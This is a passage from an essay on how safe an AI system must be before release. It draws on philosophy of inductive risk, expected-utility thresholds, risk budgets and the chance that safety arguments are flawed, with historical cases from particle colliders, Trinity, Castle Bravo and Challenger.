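Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples from factory quality control, people want high confidence before they accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but less before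 they accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

Statisticians make such a judgement whenever they choose a significance level, which sets how often a test will produce one kind of error. Rudner quoted a textbook that gave the usual levels as 5%, 1% and 0.3% and added that there was "nothing sacred" about them. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before they set off the first atomic bomb, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur. He asked why they had thought that probability was high enough, and whether they had consciously considered the question in that form.

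One objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether that is probable enough. In an AI company, the safety team would supply a number and the executives would decide. Rudner replied that to report a probability is to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so scientists must still judge whether the evidence for it is strong enough. This is only partly convincing, because a person can offer a figure as a rough estimate without accepting it as established. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, distinguishes the claim that scientists should keep moral values out of their scientific choices from the claim that they can, and argues that the risk of error challenges each in a different way. For a release decision, making the value judgement deliberately matters more than who makes it. If the executives never say how sure they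 want to be, the safety team will apply some standard out of habit.

The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price (2023) quotes at length in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, treats the matter as one of ordinary responsibility. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack. A criminal court accepts the opposite kind of error, letting some guilty people go so as to convict fewer innocent ones. Douglas considered whether society might excuse scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors, and decided against it. Other people aren't excused, which is why there are laws against reckless driving.

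Price's own version is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and suggested "big bang, low bar". He was responding to the journal *Nature*, whose editors had told people in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price objected that dismissing a risk of that size takes far more certainty than the editors could have had, though he did not claim that they were wrong about the danger. The side of an argument that would do much more harm if mistaken has more to prove, and Price thought that anyone who called this unfair had not understood risk management.

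But Price's rule covers when people may ignore a risk, not when they may take it. A developer can take a one-in-a-million danger seriously, spend a year studying it, and then release the system anyway. The bar for worrying should be lower than the bar for refusing to release, since worrying means giving up less.

Price offered a figure for the second bar. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, and he assumed about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggested this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species.

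The comparison conveys how much safer than a rocket launch such a system should be, but it is weak as a threshold. Passengers who accept a risk of one in 10 million might also accept one in a million. The benchmark also leaves out what people gain. A crash might kill 200 people, so the loss of all eight billion people alive would be about 40 million times as large. If the AI system's benefits were no greater than those of a flight, the matching limit would be one in 400 trillion. If the benefits were also 40 million times as large, the limit would still be one in 10 million. Choosing between these limits requires a calculation that includes both the gain and the loss.

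### Calculating the threshold

As before, *p* is the probability that the system is unsafe, *L* is the loss if it is, and holding it back is worth zero. Let *B* be the gain from releasing a safe system. The expected utility of releasing it is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is above zero when *B* is greater than *p*(*B* + *L*). So release beats holding back when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

In the earlier example, full release gains 1 if the system is safe and loses 10,000 if it isn't, so the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.0001. If the loss were ten times as large, the threshold would be about 1 in 100,000. Yudkowsky's discussion of relative stakes did not include this formula for *t*(*L*).

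The threshold also depends on the benefit, *B*, so the stakes-scaled rule holds only when *B* is fixed. Making a system ten times as dangerous and ten times as useful leaves the threshold unchanged. An enthusiastic developer can therefore pass easily by claiming a larger benefit, without learning anything more about safety.

To partly fix this, *B* should measure what the developer gains by releasing the system now instead of taking the next best option, which is often to keep testing. Large benefits then do little to justify releasing now if most of them will still be available next year. Suppose another year of tests would settle whether the system is safe but reduce its benefits by 1%. Then *B* is only 0.01, and the threshold falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million.

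The option of limited release also changes the answer. Limited release gains 0.3 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, so it beats holding back when *p* is below 0.3 / 100.3, or about 0.003. Moving from limited to full release adds 0.7 to the gain and 9,900 to the loss. By the same formula, full release beats limited release when *p* is below 0.7 / 9,900.7, or about 0.00007.

| Probability that the system is unsafe | Best option |
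|---|---|
| Below about 0.00007 (1 in 14,000) | Full release |
| From there to about 0.003 (1 in 330) | Limited release |
| Above that | Hold back |

Suppose *p* is 0.00008. Full release is worth about +0.20, so it beats doing nothing, but limited release is worth about +0.29. A developer who considered only full release or no release would make a modest error by choosing full release. A single number for "safe enough" is incomplete because how safe a system must be for full release depends on how good the more cautious alternatives are. If the developer found a form of limited release that kept 90% of the benefit, with the same loss of 100, the threshold for full release would drop to about 1 in 99,000.

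A threshold doesn't help much if people cannot agree on *p*. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers said that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, as Price recounts. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. By the table above, one would release fully at the managers' figure but hold back at the engineers'. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers first supported them, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, where one official had asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Price's rule would have required the managers to show that the launch was safe, but instead the engineers had to show that it was dangerous.

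### When the threshold is zero

For any finite loss, *B* / (*B* + *L*) is greater than zero if there is something to gain. If *L* is a trillion times *B*, the threshold is about one in a trillion, which is extremely strict but doesn't require certainty. The certainty rule follows only if the loss is infinite, or if avoiding disaster has absolute priority over every gain.

If a possible loss is infinite, expected value no longer distinguishes small risks from large ones. Tarsney discusses this problem in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they would have better consequences, and some decision theorists represent a strictly forbidden act by giving it a value of minus infinity. Any nonzero probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so an act with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being forbidden has the same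 expected value as one that is certain to be forbidden. If every act has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, all the expected values are undefined. Tarsney calls the result "Pascalian paralysis", after Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of an infinite reward outweighs everything finite.

A rule can give absolute priority to avoiding disaster without using infinite numbers. Someone following it compares options by their chance of disaster first, and considers the benefits only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where every word beginning with *a* comes before every word beginning with *b*, whatever the remaining letters.

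In practice, two options hardly ever tie on risk. Suppose that a system kept in a vault has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, because somebody might steal it, and that limited release has a two-in-a-billion chance but would cure most cancers. The cures make no difference under any of these versions. If the developer may accept no risk at all, both options are ruled out. If a disaster counts as an infinite loss, both are equally and infinitely bad. If avoiding disaster has absolute priority, the developer must keep the system in the vault.

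*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives a more everyday example. Anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten making, so someone who is never allowed to risk breaking a promise is not allowed to do anything. Absolute priority is just as demanding when it concerns something good. If a great work of art is worth more than any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living, and an art school has any chance of producing one, all the money now spent on those people should go to art schools. A developer who gave absolute priority to preventing disaster would likewise have to spend everything on reducing its probability, however tiny the reductions became.

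One could instead apply the priority only when disaster is certain, which Huemer calls maximal risk tolerance. This has the opposite defect, because almost nothing is certain and a developer who followed it would almost never have to give anything up.

Some philosophers have nevertheless tried to build the precautionary principle on absolute priority. Their models keep all the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity, which is closely related to the Archimedean condition. Stefánsson argues that all such models either permit choices that go round in a circle, lead to paralysis, or give extreme importance to the smallest difference in value possible in the situation. To illustrate the third problem, suppose that catastrophes begin at a million deaths and have absolute priority over lesser harms. Then the millionth death matters more than any number of ordinary goods, while the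 one before it does not.

Very large finite losses cause a milder form of the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a problem for nearly every approach, which is that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can dominate decisions. In the version known as Pascal's mugging, someone describes a loss so vast that people must act on it however little they believe the story. The formula above doesn't prevent this, because a larger *L* always lowers the threshold. Price conceded that the objection was reasonable and replied that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He added that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That reply works for AI if those claims are sound, but it doesn't fix the formula.

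Some proposals would give AI systems absolute rules of this kind. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026), an independent researcher, argues for his own protocol, under which an AI system carries out an action only if the action meets every condition on a list. In his example, a platform's software is highly confident that a user is abusing an account and is about to disable it. Despite that confidence, the software has to wait or ask a person if nobody has sufficiently verified the context. This avoids paralysis because each condition is either met or not. But someone still has to decide how much verification is sufficient, which is Rudner's problem again. Lavi leaves open how to choose and calibrate the conditions.

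### Forbidding only the larger risks

A natural fix is to forbid only risks above a fixed limit and weigh costs and benefits as usual below it. The developer in the vault example could then release the cancer cure.

But any particular limit looks arbitrary. Tarsney imagines someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It would be odd if going to the game were fine when there was a 27% chance they had promised, but forbidden at 28%.

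Tarsney answers this objection with a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose that keeping a promise is infinitely good, breaking one is infinitely bad, and going to a game is more fun than painting. If the chance that someone promised to paint is 50% or more, painting has at least as high a chance as the game of reaching every level of value, so they have no reason to go to the game. At 49%, the game has a higher chance of being at least as good as an enjoyable afternoon, so the argument no longer applies.

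So the limit is principled but very lenient. Tarsney admits that a judge should not feel free to punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and says that stricter principles may also apply. He also holds that the limit can fall close to zero when people are unsure about much else that affects the value of their options. For the developer's three options, the simple version gives no limit. Holding back is worth zero whether or not the system is dangerous, so full release has a better chance of reaching +1 unless disaster is certain. The argument about Petunia works only if doing one's duty is infinitely good, and few people think that about leaving a product unreleased.

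Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem that arises wherever the limit is set. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. Suppose it is right to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people but absolutely wrong to shoot one who does not know what is about to happen, and nobody can tell which kind either skier is.

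Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot, judged separately, is then permitted. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so shooting both is forbidden. If the marksman can also hit both skiers with one bullet, it would be strange to forbid that shot but allow him to kill them with two.

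Huemer turned the complaint into a principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb that is safe if you cut either the red wire or the blue wire but explodes if you cut both. The skiers' case is different because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

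A defender of limits could apply the limit to whole sequences of acts. Huemer responds with the example of a court system that convicts people only when their chance of being innocent is a thousandth of the permitted limit. Over millions of trials, the courts will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the rule would close a system that seems more than careful enough. The defender could instead apply the limit to each potential victim separately, since no single defendant faces much risk. But in another of Huemer's examples, that rule forbids a soldier with a 10% limit to shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but allows him to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

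The same defect would be serious in a rule for AI. A release that is certain to kill 8,000 people, chosen at random from the world's population, gives each person a one-in-a-million risk of death. So does a release that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. A limit on individual risk treats the two releases alike, although only the second could end humanity.

Huemer concludes that giving up absolute priority is simplest. If a disaster that is sure to happen counts against an act with some large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of disaster counts against it with weight *p* × *W*. Two such risks then weigh about twice as much as one, and if the gains are also twice as large, two acts that are worth doing separately are worth doing together. This is in effect the stakes-scaled rule with a threshold derived from expected utility.

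In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend the view that some considerations, such as saving a life, outweigh any number of lesser ones, such as relieving mild headaches. They think that Huemer and other critics rejected this view too soon, and they argue that its supporters can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) likewise argues that theories with absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

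Finite utilities can reproduce such a priority if the value of the lesser good has a ceiling. Suppose that a life is worth 100 and that each additional headache relieved adds less value than the last, so that the total approaches 1 but never reaches it. Then relieving headaches is never worth a life, however many there are, but relieving enough of them is worth a risk to a life of just under 1 in 100. This limit comes from the ratio of the two values, so it is no more arbitrary than they are. Two Rights also still holds, because the value of relieving a second batch of headaches depends on how many one has already relieved.

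A ceiling on benefits is believable for headaches but much less so for lives. The ten people below the second skier are worth as much as the ten below the first. If AI systems mainly offered entertainment, their benefits could plausibly level off, so that no amount of entertainment would justify more than a certain total risk. But their supporters also expect them to cure diseases, and it is hard to see why the thousandth cure should count for less than the first just because a company has already released 999 systems.

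### A thousand releases

The skiers' problem matters for AI because developers release many systems. Suppose each has a 0.00005 probability of causing a disaster, independently of the others. That is below the threshold of 0.00007, so each full release is justified when considered alone. The chance that at least one of 1,000 such releases ends in disaster is 1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

| Number of releases | Chance of at least one disaster |
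|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 39% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If all the systems rely on the same safety method, which either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the chance of disaster over the whole series could be as low as 0.005%. It can't be higher than 5%, the sum of the separate risks, whether or not the risks are independent. But these figures assume a 0.005% risk for every release, and later systems may be more powerful and more dangerous than earlier ones.

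Someone who maximises expected utility will accept the whole series, because each release is worth about +0.5 and the series about +490 if a disaster would end it. If a 4.9% chance of disaster seems intolerable for that gain, the values in the example are wrong. The loss would have to be about 20,000, twice the original figure, for the series to be no better than doing nothing. A single release would then be no better than doing nothing either, because with constant gains and losses the calculation always favours the same choice for one release as for a thousand. The total is a useful check on the original values because people find it easier to judge a 5% chance of disaster than a 0.005% one.

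The result of a fixed limit depends on whether it applies to each release or to the whole series. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 for each release, every release passes, and the series carries almost 500 times that risk. If the same limit covers the whole series, only the first two releases pass. For 1,000 releases to stay within it, each would need a risk of about 1 in 10 million, which is also Price's figure for a flight.

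A developer could also get around a limit on single releases by dividing a large release into many small ones, which is the two-bullet solution, or by assessing each danger separately. If a system has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a disaster, split evenly among cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, each danger has a 1 in 12,000 chance and passes the limit when assessed separately. Barrington (2022) discusses this weakness, called partition sensitivity, in a study of proposals to ignore improbable outcomes.

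Tarsney would let people judge each choice separately, without holding the total risk against them. He admits the awkward consequence that someone may shoot both skiers with one bullet if they could also have shot them separately, but not if the single shot is the only one available. He prefers this to the alternatives because he thinks any absolute prohibition has to draw a strange line somewhere. In his example, most people would let someone take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. They would presumably let a thousand people in different places do the same, although it is then almost certain that an innocent person will die. It is hard to say why one person may not take all thousand risks, or take them at once by pressing a single button. A few more such steps lead to the conclusion that one may kill ten known innocents to save 10,000 people.

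Tarsney's argument is aimed at people who think killing is absolutely forbidden. Someone who wants to limit the chance of human extinction cares about the total risk across all releases, because a disaster from any one of them would be enough. They would set a risk budget, which is a maximum probability of disaster for the whole programme, and let each release use up part of it.

It isn't obvious how to divide such a budget. Suppose the total risk allowed is 1 in 1,000. Dividing it equally requires knowing how many releases there will be. If each release may use half of what remains, the budget never runs out, but the eleventh system's risk can be no more than about 1 in 2 million. An annual budget is easier to run but doesn't cap the total, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year adds up to about 9.5% over a century.

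After 500 safe releases in the series above, the chance of disaster in the remaining 500 is about 2.5%. A developer who looks only ahead will see no reason to count the risk already taken, because it can't hurt anyone now. But if nobody counts it, the budget is never used up. A risk budget therefore restrains people only if they commit to it in advance and somebody holds them to it.

Companies can't limit the total risk by each keeping to a separate budget, because the risks add up. If 20 developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2%. A shared budget avoids this but raises Huemer's question of whose acts count towards it. If juries had to allow for the risks that all other juries had taken, they would need ever stronger evidence of guilt as the number of trials grew, and a defendant's verdict would depend on how many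 other people had already been tried. Tarsney finds it similarly implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, merely because the second has used up a lifetime "moral risk budget".

This objection is stronger against risk budgets for juries than against those for AI developers. A defendant has a claim to the same standard of proof as everyone else, but a company has no comparable claim to release a product. Fishing quotas already work like risk budgets. A boat that has caught its share must stop, even though its next fish is no different from its first, because the fleet as a whole could exhaust the stock.

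Whoever kept the shared budget would need a risk estimate for every release, and the companies supplying the estimates would have a reason to make them low. They would have to decide whether an update counts as a new release, and they would need authority over developers in other countries, whose systems add to the same total risk. They would also have to be able to refuse a system as safe as any before it if earlier releases had used up the budget.

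## What if the argument for safety is itself mistaken?

Applying a threshold or a risk budget requires an estimate of *p*, which people have to produce by reasoning. Suppose experts examine a machine and report a one-in-a-billion chance that it will destroy a city. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued in *Probing the Improbable* that it would be naive to take such a figure at face value. The experts have estimated the chance of disaster if their argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. Among a billion arguments that seemed equally careful, many would probably have hidden flaws.

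### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Let *X* mean that the disaster happens and *A* that the argument is sound. By the ordinary rules of probability,

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

The overall risk, *P*(*X*), is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. The experts report *P*(*X* | *A*), the risk if their argument is sound, but someone deciding whether to switch on the machine needs *P*(*X*).

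In an example from Ord and colleagues, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the disaster did happen, an error by the experts would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The same reasoning applies if the experts call the disaster impossible, because *P*(*X*) can be above zero even when *P*(*X* | *A*) is zero.

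If an estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. With a middling estimate such as 10%, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, and a small chance of error would hardly matter.

The correction can change a release decision. Suppose a safety team estimates a one-in-a-million chance that its system is unsafe, but the chance is 5% if the team's argument is flawed. With the values used earlier, full release is best when the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 0.00007, and limited release is best when it is between that and about 0.003.

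| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall probability that the system is unsafe | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | Full release |
| 0.1% | about 0.00005 | Full release |
| 1% | about 0.0005 | Limited release |
| 10% | about 0.005 | Hold back |

The choice changes from full to limited release when the chance of a flaw reaches about 0.14%, and from limited release to holding back at about 6%. The team's own figure has almost no effect on these thresholds. If a year of further analysis lowered that figure from one in a million to one in a billion, the overall risk in the third row would still be about 0.0005. The year would be better used to look for errors in the argument or to reduce the harm an error would do.

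### How often do careful arguments fail?

Whether the chance of a flaw is nearer 0.1% or 1% therefore matters a lot, but nobody keeps statistics on failed safety arguments. Ord and colleagues started instead from the rate at which journals retract papers. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. The researchers who measured it estimated that it would be between 0.1% and 1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions were for honest mistakes, not misconduct. Ord and colleagues treated the retraction rate as a lower bound on serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when somebody notices a problem.

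Ord and colleagues also divided an argument into three parts, each of which can fail: the theory behind it, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay also heats the Earth. As an example of a calculation error, they cited the spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units and another used metric ones. They also noted that hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, despite simple sums and strong reasons to get them right. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, so Ord and colleagues suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation.

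These figures are rough, and some may be too high and others too low. Physicists may make fewer serious mistakes than medical researchers. Many mistakes are also harmless. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, but mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Ord and colleagues called the Mars Climate Orbiter the Mars Climate Observer, which doesn't affect their argument. *P*(not *A*) should include only errors that could overturn the conclusion. One in 1,000 seems a reasonable starting point for careful work by a good team, but it is a guess based on evidence from other fields.

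### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tried their method on two particle colliders. Some people feared that one of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. The usual answer is that the Moon and stars have survived billions of years of similar and often more violent collisions caused by cosmic rays.

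A study that formed a key part of RHIC's safety case put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which Ord and colleagues said would "easily overshadow" the risk estimate.

That comparison is a little too quick, because a 0.3% chance of a flaw does not imply a 0.3% chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw adds more than the stated risk only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, is above about 1 in 1.5 million. Most people would probably accept that it is, but this is a further assumption.

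In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People could never find themselves on a planet that had already been destroyed, so even if such disasters were common, every observer would see a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. RHIC had been running for five years by then. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using a model of when planets form and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed something important, but the repaired argument supported the same conclusion even more strongly. The episode is good evidence that *P*(not *A*) is not tiny, but it doesn't suggest that *P*(*X* | not *A*) is large.

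The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A 2008 safety study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. According to several physical theories, any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays should already have made equally dangerous black holes on Earth. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

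Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in print. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk would be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the risk given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶. Physicists would need a second argument, stronger than the first, to show that the risk would be that low if the first one failed.

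Ord and colleagues asked how low the probability of disaster would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths (a figure they chose for illustration), the overall probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume that without a substantive reason. They concluded that the safety study should not settle the question, though they expected the collider to start up regardless, as it did. The Earth's survival since then proves little, because the outcome would almost certainly have been the same if the risk had been one in a million.

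### Chains and safeguards

The 30-step argument for RHIC's safety fails if any step is wrong, whereas the three-layered argument for the LHC's safety resembles a set of safeguards, which protects people as long as one of them works.

A safety argument quickly becomes less reliable as it depends on more assumptions. As mentioned in the discussion of Worley's advice, ten independent assumptions that are each 99% likely to be true have about a 90% chance of all being true. With 30 such assumptions the chance is about 74%, and with 100 it is about 37%. People tend to overlook this because each assumption looks solid when they inspect it on its own.

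Combining safeguards makes it much less likely that all of them fail together, provided they fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time both fail only 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut or a technician who set both up wrongly, that cause disables both 0.1% of the time. Separate failures that coincide add less than 0.01%.

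| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

In the right-hand column, the third safeguard adds almost no protection. Reducing the shared part of the failures from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, since two safeguards would then fail together only about 0.02% of the time. An intelligent intruder makes joint failures more likely, because someone who has learned to defeat one safeguard may know how to defeat others like it.

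Shared causes have the opposite effect on a chain of assumptions. If ten assumptions, each 99% likely, tend to be true or false together, the chance that all ten hold rises from about 90% towards 99%. Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be too pessimistic about a long argument and too optimistic about a stack of safeguards, and the second mistake leads to false assurance.

People can also make this mistake when estimating the risk from AI. In a Swiss-cheese model, each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and disaster happens only if the holes line up. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a variant of this model to discuss the threat AI poses to human survival. Commenting on their paper in *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argued that for someone with no reason to favour one estimate over another, the structural relationships between the layers make the probability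 of disaster higher than it first appears.

The mathematical case for the error-tolerance rule rests on the difference between chains and safeguards. Suppose the laboratory runs its AI system on a closed network that is isolated only if ten assumptions are true, each with a 99% chance. The chance that the network isn't isolated is then about 9.6%. The staff could add a second barrier that works even if the network fails, such as keeping all passwords for real machines somewhere else. If that barrier also rests on ten assumptions of the same quality, and the two barriers are independent, both fail only about 0.9% of the time. To do as well with the network alone, the staff would have to make each of its ten assumptions about eleven times less likely to be false. Even if a tenth of the failures share a cause, both barriers fail only about 1.7% of the time.

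In the formula, the danger from a flawed argument is *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*). People following the certainty rule try to reduce the second factor by checking the argument, while those following the error-tolerance rule try to reduce the first by making a mistake less likely to end in disaster. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold reduction in either cuts the danger tenfold. But checking seems to have a limit, if good scientists still publish seriously flawed papers at a rate of one in 1,000 or more. In the release example, with a 1% chance of a flaw, a separate safeguard that stopped nine disasters in ten would cut the chance of disaster given a flaw from 5% to 0.5%. The overall risk would fall to about 0.00005, low enough for full release.

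This arithmetic is a good reason to add independent safeguards, but it does not support the error-tolerance rule's outright ban on plans without them.

### Trinity

In 1953 Rudner asked what probability of safety the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they set off the first atomic bomb. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan's interview with Hans Bethe, the physicist who led the project's theoretical division, gives part of the answer. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later did a better one. Horgan asked whether Bethe had been completely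 certain by the Trinity test in July 1945 that it would not happen, and Bethe said yes. His only worry had been that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

Three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations in 1946, a year after the test. They found that the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, so no self-sustaining reaction was "likely to be started" (their report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a dangerous value. They still allowed for a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Pessimistic values protect against errors in those values, but not against the omission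 of a process that nobody thought to include. Ord and colleagues likewise say that conservative estimates are not enough.

The famous threshold, which comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, is harder to establish. As Horgan recounts it, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided to go ahead with the project only if the chance was below three in one million. The second figure is nine times the first, and it is a limit rather than an estimate. Bethe rejected the story, saying that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

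So nobody should cite Compton's threshold as an established fact, but it is still useful to ask what a limit of three in a million would have required. Suppose the chance of igniting the air was only 1 in 1,000 if the calculation was flawed. To stay within the limit, the scientists would have needed at least 99.7% confidence that the calculation had no serious flaw. That confidence may have been justified, since several of the best physicists alive had looked at the calculation. But Bethe mentioned that in 1942 the same group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and igniting it turned out to be very difficult. They had misjudged a closely related reaction, though the error happened to be in a harmless direction.

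### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, on 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands, and this time the error was in the opposite direction. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15, according to Ord and colleagues, who cite the online Nuclear Weapon Archive. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

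The designers understood the physics, but their model left out what lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would do in the explosion. It contributed most of the energy. The true yield was almost twice the top of their range, so the range was wrong as well as the best guess. The designers were among the world's leading experts, and they knew that lives depended on the answer.

Castle Bravo shows that experts can make a serious error even when the stakes are high. It is weak evidence of how often such calculations fail, because it was picked out as a famous mistake.

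### Challenger

The argument for the space shuttle's safety was much worse. Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, gives the two estimates quoted earlier of the chance of losing a shuttle: roughly 1 in 100 from the working engineers and 1 in 100,000 from management. At management's figure, he noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

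A safety officer reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets outside the shuttle programme and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable with the technology of the time. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that these figures were for unmanned rockets and that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

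The engineers disagreed about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

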